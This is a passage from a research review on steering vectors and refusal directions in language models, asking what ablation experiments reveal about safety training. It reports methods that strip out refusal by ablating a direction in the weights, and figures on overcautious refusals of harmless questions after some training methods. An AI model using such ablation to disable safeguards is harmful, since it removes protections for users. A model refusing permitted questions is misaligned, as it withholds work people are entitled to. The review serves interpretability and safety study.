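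With the vectors added, the base model followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. It scored close to the official instruct version on 25 short tasks graded by another language model. Its main weakness was that it often wrote the user's next message instead of ending its turn. With one of the better sets of vectors, this typically happened after six to eight exchanges.

The experiment shows that steering vectors far smaller than a model's activations can make a base model act like an assistant, at least when the base model has probably been trained on a good deal of chatbot text. It doesn't show that ordinary post-training changes activations in the same way, and the author suspects that post-training works through a very different mechanism. The evaluation also didn't test whether the steered model refused harmful requests.

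Comparing concept directions before and after training can show whether training only translated a model's activations. A translation preserves the differences between average activations, so every difference-in-means direction should stay the same. Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this pattern. The directions for traits such as sycophancy are nearly identical in the earliest layers of the base and chat versions, but their similarity then falls. For some traits, it recovers to about 0.9 around a third of the way through the network.

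Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the relations between 20 such directions. They relied on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values such as benevolence and universalism lie close together, and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity lie far apart. With 20 values spaced 18° apart, two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

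cos(18° × k),

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites.

For each value, the team contrasted answers that expressed it with neutral ones. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors and compared the remaining similarities between vectors with the theory. For difference-in-means vectors, the rank correlation was 0.46 in the base version of Qwen3.5 9B and 0.24 in the instruct version. The correlation was lower in the instruct version for all seven steering methods they tried, although three had shown no significant match even in the base model.

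A translation would have left these similarities unchanged. So would an equal contraction in every direction or a rotation of all the vectors together, because neither changes the angles between them. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen's value directions relate to one another. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a weaker match with Schwartz's circle doesn't show what the new arrangement is.

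### Comparing regions across models

The claim that training moves different models to different regions is hard to test because separately pretrained models don't share a coordinate system. If we rotated all of a model's activations in the same way and adjusted its weights to compensate, it would write exactly the same text, but its default character would have different coordinates. This problem also undermined the transfer test with political directions.

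Such a rotation preserves angles, so researchers can compare how each model arranges the same set of concepts. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role vector aligned with a component and correlated the results between models. The models shared a main axis, the first component, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair, but differed on the lesser ones. On the second component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89, while Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs.

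The traits most similar to the default character also differ somewhat between models. Gemma's include "calm" and "methodical", Qwen's "pensive" and "meticulous", and Llama's "patient" and "diplomatic". These are among the top five of 240 traits for each model, and small differences in similarity could reorder the list. Comparing the default's similarity to all 240 traits across models would be better.

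Even a clear difference between two instruct models might have come from pretraining. Abootorabi and colleagues found that base models already varied in how well they matched Schwartz's circle, with scores of 0.20 for Falcon 7B, 0.32 for Mistral 7B and 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers would therefore need to compare the base models in the same way. If two instruct models are more alike than their base models were, training has drawn them toward a common region.

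Another test would map one model's activations onto another's. Researchers could fit the map on ordinary text run through both base models, then use it to carry over the average shift in activations between the first model's base and instruct versions. If adding that shift made the second base model behave like its own instruct version, the two companies' training would have pushed in similar directions. Failure would be hard to interpret unless the same map had already transferred some unrelated concept successfully.

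Comparing versions of a single model doesn't require such a map. *Intrinsic Guardrails* reports that personality vectors from an instruct model still worked in copies that harmful fine-tuning had corrupted. This suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's character while leaving the arrangement of its traits largely intact. But this result can't show whether two separately pretrained models ended up in the same region.

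Comparing models by their behaviour avoids the problem of coordinates, though two models can behave alike for different internal reasons. The results also depend on the subject. Chat models from many companies give much the same denial when asked about their feelings, while Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 give opposing accounts of the same political events. Two models could therefore share a region for one kind of answer and occupy different regions for another.

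## What steering experiments can and cannot show about training

Much of the evidence about refusal, denials of feeling and the assistant persona comes from altering a model that its developer has already trained. To get from such an experiment to a claim about training, researchers usually reason along these lines, whether or not they spell it out:

1. Removing direction v from an instruct model brings behaviour B back.
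2. So v was holding B down.
3. So training installed v to hold B down.

Kim and colleagues' argument about consciousness has this structure, except that they regard the suppression as a side effect of training against misuse. Each line can be true while the next is false, and the word "back" makes even the first line depend on an assumption.

### Whether the behaviour is old or new

Saying that safety training holds a behavior back implies that the model would have shown it without that training, but a steering experiment shows only that the altered model does. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3, the model wrote about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and nobody concluded that Alibaba had trained it to suppress mentions of Pearl Harbor. The mistake would be obvious there because the answer is absurd, but it is much harder to notice when the altered model writes something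 plausible, such as that it is conscious.

A minimal control is to repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same size. If the random vector produces the behaviour too, the steering result means little, just as a probe's success means little if it also succeeds on shuffled labels. Maczan's Qwen result failed this control. Passing it shows only that v in particular affects B, and the behaviour could still be new.

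Researchers would like to compare a safety-trained model with one trained on the same instructions and conversations but without the safety examples. Companies don't normally release such a model. The base model isn't quite equivalent, because it also lacks the training that teaches a model to answer questions. Researchers use the ablated model as a proxy, but they have to test how good a proxy it is.

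### What else the direction does

If B did exist before safety fine-tuning, removing v could bring it back either because v blocked B or because v had some other function that affected B indirectly. The refusal direction, for example, also affects how readily models correct false premises. Conversely, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering toward traits unrelated to refusal can weaken refusal.

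Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked at which words a refusal vector promotes as it passes through individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector promoted words like "prohibition" and "forbidding" through one head, "malignant" through another, and "integrity" and "honesty" through a third. These words are only illustrations the researchers picked from longer lists, but they suggest that a single vector can carry ideas of harm, refusal and honesty at once, and that removing it removes all three.

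The same study shows why a successful vector need not be the one the model itself uses. Cheng and colleagues found refusal vectors by three methods: taking a difference in means, training a vector to predict the desired answers, and training one on preferences. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect, and found that about a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of it. In the two models where they compared the methods, the sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others.

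Quite different vectors can trigger the same later computation. This makes it more likely that the computation is real and that no single vector is "the" refusal mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, which supports the same conclusions.

### Refusal that returns without the direction

If v is what makes a model refuse, a model that starts refusing again should have regained v. Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested something close to this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). They built refusal ablation into the weights of five instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which they estimate only about 0.1% of examples were refusals.

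The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%, and supervised fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. Qwen3 14B went from 12% to 86%, and SOLAR 10.7B ended at 62%, slightly above the 60% it had started with. By the researchers' measure, the ablation lost 69% of its effect on average. Yet across all their runs, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights. The small change it made along the edited direction barely resembled the original pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.071.

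In a separate experiment with RLHF, the ablation lost only 2% of its effect. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing this result with the one for supervised fine-tuning, because the two experiments used different data and settings, so it doesn't show that RLHF is gentler. The supervised data contained written refusals, whereas the RLHF run only penalised harmful answers after the model had produced them.

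The most obvious explanation is that the models learned to refuse by another route. Another possibility is that a tiny change to the weights restored much of the activation along the refusal direction, which measuring the weights alone wouldn't reveal. DPO, for example, changed GPT-2's weights very little but still shifted its activations enough to cut toxicity by more than half.

Training can restore a behaviour without reversing the edit that removed it, so an edit can presumably remove a trained behaviour without reversing the training. An ablated model may therefore refuse as rarely as a model without safety training and still be very different from it.

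### Whether training installed the direction

Even if v suppresses B, v may have existed before safety training. Experiments on base models suggested that this was the case for refusal, and that training put an existing distinction to a new use.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a simplified case in which the researchers also controlled pretraining. They trained models on copying tasks and then fine-tuned them to refuse one. Refusal came to depend on the components that had been most important after pretraining, which varied with how evenly pretraining had balanced the tasks. If large models behave similarly, two companies could use the same safety data and still end up with different refusal mechanisms.

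There is also evidence that training shapes the direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked why refusals of so many different requests should depend on so few directions, and traced the answer partly to how refusals begin. Suppose a training example teaches the model to open its answer with the word r. If h is the activation just before the model picks its first word, a small training step pushes h toward

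h + γ(w_r − p₁w₁ − p₂w₂ − …).

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score the word r, the other w's are the vectors for every word in the vocabulary, the p's are the probabilities the model currently gives those words, and γ is the step size. The push goes toward the refusal's first word and away from what the model would otherwise have written. If nearly every refusal in the data opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", then nearly every push contains the vector for "I".

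A quantity called stable rank measures roughly how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the first words of the refusals in a dataset, it is simply

1 / (share of refusals that open with the commonest word).

Labunets fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. The stable rank, which measures how varied the openings are, is 1.25 if 80% of refusals open with "I" and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. With more varied openings, the refusal-related activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction stopped fewer refusals, even though he compared the models at about the same refusal rate.

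There may then be few refusal directions partly because developers write refusals in repetitive ways. If so, the low number is weak evidence for suppression, since a company could train a model to suppress the same content with more varied apologies. However, the evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, which had already learned to refuse before the chemistry experiment began.

### Where steering acts and where training acts

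Steering could also reach a behaviour through different parts of the network from the ones training changed. Cheng and colleagues looked for the parts that refusal steering depends on. Their result concerns attention heads, each of which does two things. It first decides where to look. Each token i has a query qᵢ and every token j up to that point has a key kⱼ, and, leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

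aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ),

where softmax turns the scores for all the j's into shares that add up to one. This is the QK circuit. The head then copies information from the tokens it looks at:

output for token i = aᵢ₁·OV(h₁) + aᵢ₂·OV(h₂) + …

The OV circuit consists of the head's value and output matrices, and OV(h) is the result of passing the activation h through them. This circuit determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, while QK determines which positions those are.

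To separate the effects of the QK and OV parts, the team ran each model without steering, saved every head's attention pattern, and then ran the model with steering while holding those patterns fixed. Steering normally made Gemma 2 2B refuse all 100 harmless requests. It still refused 97 with the QK part frozen in this way, but only 43 with the OV part frozen instead. Averaged over three models and both directions of steering, freezing QK reduced the effect by 8.83% and freezing OV reduced it by 64%.

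This is partly because the researchers added the same vector to every token. Doing so shifts every key by the same amount, and adding the same amount to all attention scores doesn't change the softmax output. For example, scores of 1 and 3 give shares of 12% and 88%, and so do scores of 6 and 8. The cancellation isn't complete, because steering also changes the queries and the model rescales its activations before computing attention. Still, this kind of steering is badly suited to changing which tokens a model attends to. Training can change the query and key matrices themselves, so it doesn't have this limitation.

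In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) subtracted base weights from aligned weights in 14 pairs of models to see how alignment changes those matrices. At each layer, they took the 50 directions that account for most of the variation in the activations and measured what share of each matrix's change lay along them. The share was 2.08 times what would be expected by chance for the query and key matrices, 1.36 times for the value matrices and the matrices that feed into the MLPs, and 1.28 times for the matrices that write back into the residual stream.

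This result does not show that alignment mostly changes which tokens a model attends to. The measure compares the orientations of changes and ignores their size. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, 50 random directions would contain about 1.2% of a change, so 2.08 times chance is only about 2.5%. The pattern is also not specific to alignment, since the last stretch of ordinary pretraining produced a figure of 3.30 in the small model Pythia-410M. When Ruscio and Thompson fine-tuned one group of matrices at a time, training only the query and key matrices achieved 83% of the improvement from training all the matrices, while training any one of the other groups achieved about as much as training them all.

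Together, the two studies suggest, but do not establish, that steering works through what attention copies while training works through which tokens it attends to. Cheng and colleagues measured how much less effective refusal steering becomes when they freeze a pathway, while Ruscio and Thompson measured the orientation of weight changes from alignment in general, mostly in different models. A direct test would replace an instruct model's query and key matrices with those of its base model, measure how much of its trained behaviour survives, and then do the same with the value and output matrices.

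### Why one vector works on some prompts and not others

Steering results also vary from prompt to prompt, which makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that badly chosen vectors are only part of the cause. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and steering along one will also affect others.

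For a given prompt, they define the axis of the "cylinder" as the change that would take the model from its current answer to a fluent answer expressing the target concept. This change is a sum of contributions from several concepts. A steering vector averaged over many prompts is usually a little off this axis, and the side it falls on affects whether it works.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the target concept lies along (1, 1). One prompt needs the change (5, 0), which combines (2, 2) from the target concept and (3, −2) from other concepts. A second prompt needs (4, 3), which combines (2, 2) from the target concept and (2, 1) from others. The steering vector (3, 1) is about 18° from both changes, so judged by angle alone, it should work equally well for both prompts. But it points closer to the target concept than the first change does, and further from it than the second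 change does. On Gao and colleagues' account, the vector is therefore more likely to bring out the concept for the first prompt.

In a real model, the deviation can point anywhere in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and only some sectors of that plane help. The researchers argue that one can estimate how far a vector is from the axis, but not whether it falls in a helpful sector, because many different mixtures of concepts could add up to the same change. If so, one could predict general trends but not individual outcomes. They report the expected pattern across 100 concepts and several models. The theory assumes an idealised space in which every point corresponds to one particular output, which may not be true of real activations.

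If the hypothesis is roughly right, a failed steering experiment is only weak evidence that a concept plays no part in an answer. The hypothesis may also explain some of the uneven results with denials of feeling, where researchers often used few prompts. A success on a few prompts is equally hard to generalise, so average effects over large, varied sets of prompts are much stronger evidence than striking examples.

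### One base model, several kinds of training

The most direct way to study training is to vary it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) and trained each in three ways. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another was fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe. The last was ORPO, a method that combines supervised learning with preferences between pairs of answers. The resulting models behaved quite differently, as Gemma's results show:

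| Gemma 2 9B after | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of safe questions that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |

In all three model families, each kind of training also moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions, while training with reasoning gave a more distinct one. These differences count against the idea that safety training works in much the same way whatever the method.

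Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but for ORPO the match is only partial. The two supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset. This difference could explain why the ORPO models gave fewer unsafe answers. It can't easily explain how similar the methods' directions were, because the two supervised methods shared their prompts but produced less similar directions than two methods that didn't.

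In reasoning models, whether the model refuses may be determined only during its reasoning, after the prompt ends. If the team measured activations at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, the refusal direction could look different even if the same mechanism eventually produced the refusal. The researchers also kept the random seed fixed, so the study doesn't show how much two runs of the same method would differ.

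The models also responded differently to steering. Pushing Llama toward refusal soon destroyed its ability to answer factual questions, with accuracy falling from 35.5% to zero in the supervised version, while Gemma's accuracy barely changed. Someone who tested only Llama might have concluded that refusal and knowledge are inseparable.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) used a similar design for models that process images, training them with four methods. Refusal rates depended on both the method and the model. However, the models were refusing to answer questions that the image couldn't settle, and the paper compared the training methods only on behaviour.

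### Checkpoints between training stages

A few developers publish the model from each stage of training. Labunets used the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B to find out when a working refusal direction appears. Removing the direction computed from the base model changed almost nothing, but the base model rarely refused, so there was little refusal to reduce. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts and had a direction whose removal reduced refusals. That direction stayed much the same through the later stages, but removing it had a considerably larger effect after DPO than before. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in their data and optimisation as well as their objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

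When a base model seldom refuses, adding a direction is more informative than removing one. Du and colleagues added the refusal direction from the Llama 3.1 8B base model to a supervised fine-tuned version of that model, which then refused 85% of inputs. The base model refused fewer when the same direction was added. They suggest that the direction works poorly in Meta's instruct model because DPO had reduced that model's general tendency to refuse, but DPO was only one part of Meta's training.

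### Comparing the ablated model with the base model

The claim that an ablation restores something needs three models: the base model, the instruct model and the ablated instruct model. For any score, such as how much mind a model attributes to technology, one can then calculate

recovery = (ablated − instruct) / (base − instruct).

A recovery value near 1 means that ablation returned the score to the base model's level. Kim and colleagues' models rated technology 1.88 on average before ablation and 3.66 after it. If the base models would have given 3.7, recovery is 0.98 and "restores" is a fair description. If they would have given 2.0, recovery is about 15 and most of the increase is new rather than restored. Either case is possible without ratings from the base models.

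One matching average could be a coincidence, so the comparison should cover many questions and the whole spread of answers to each. A base model needs a few sample questions and answers in its prompt before it will answer reliably. Those samples can influence its answers, so all three models should get the same ones.

Existing studies have made parts of this comparison. Du et al. and Herring et al. intervened in both base and trained models, while Lake et al. compared the substantive answers of base and trained models. A study combining these approaches would check both the ablated model's refusal rate and whether its substantive answers match the base model's.

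The cleanest design would add a fourth model, trained from the same base on everything except the safety examples. Nguyen and colleagues could have trained one on their 16,000 ordinary prompts alone, but they compared their trained models only with the base. The controlled pair of models in OpenAI's safe-completion study comes closer to this design, but both had some safety training.
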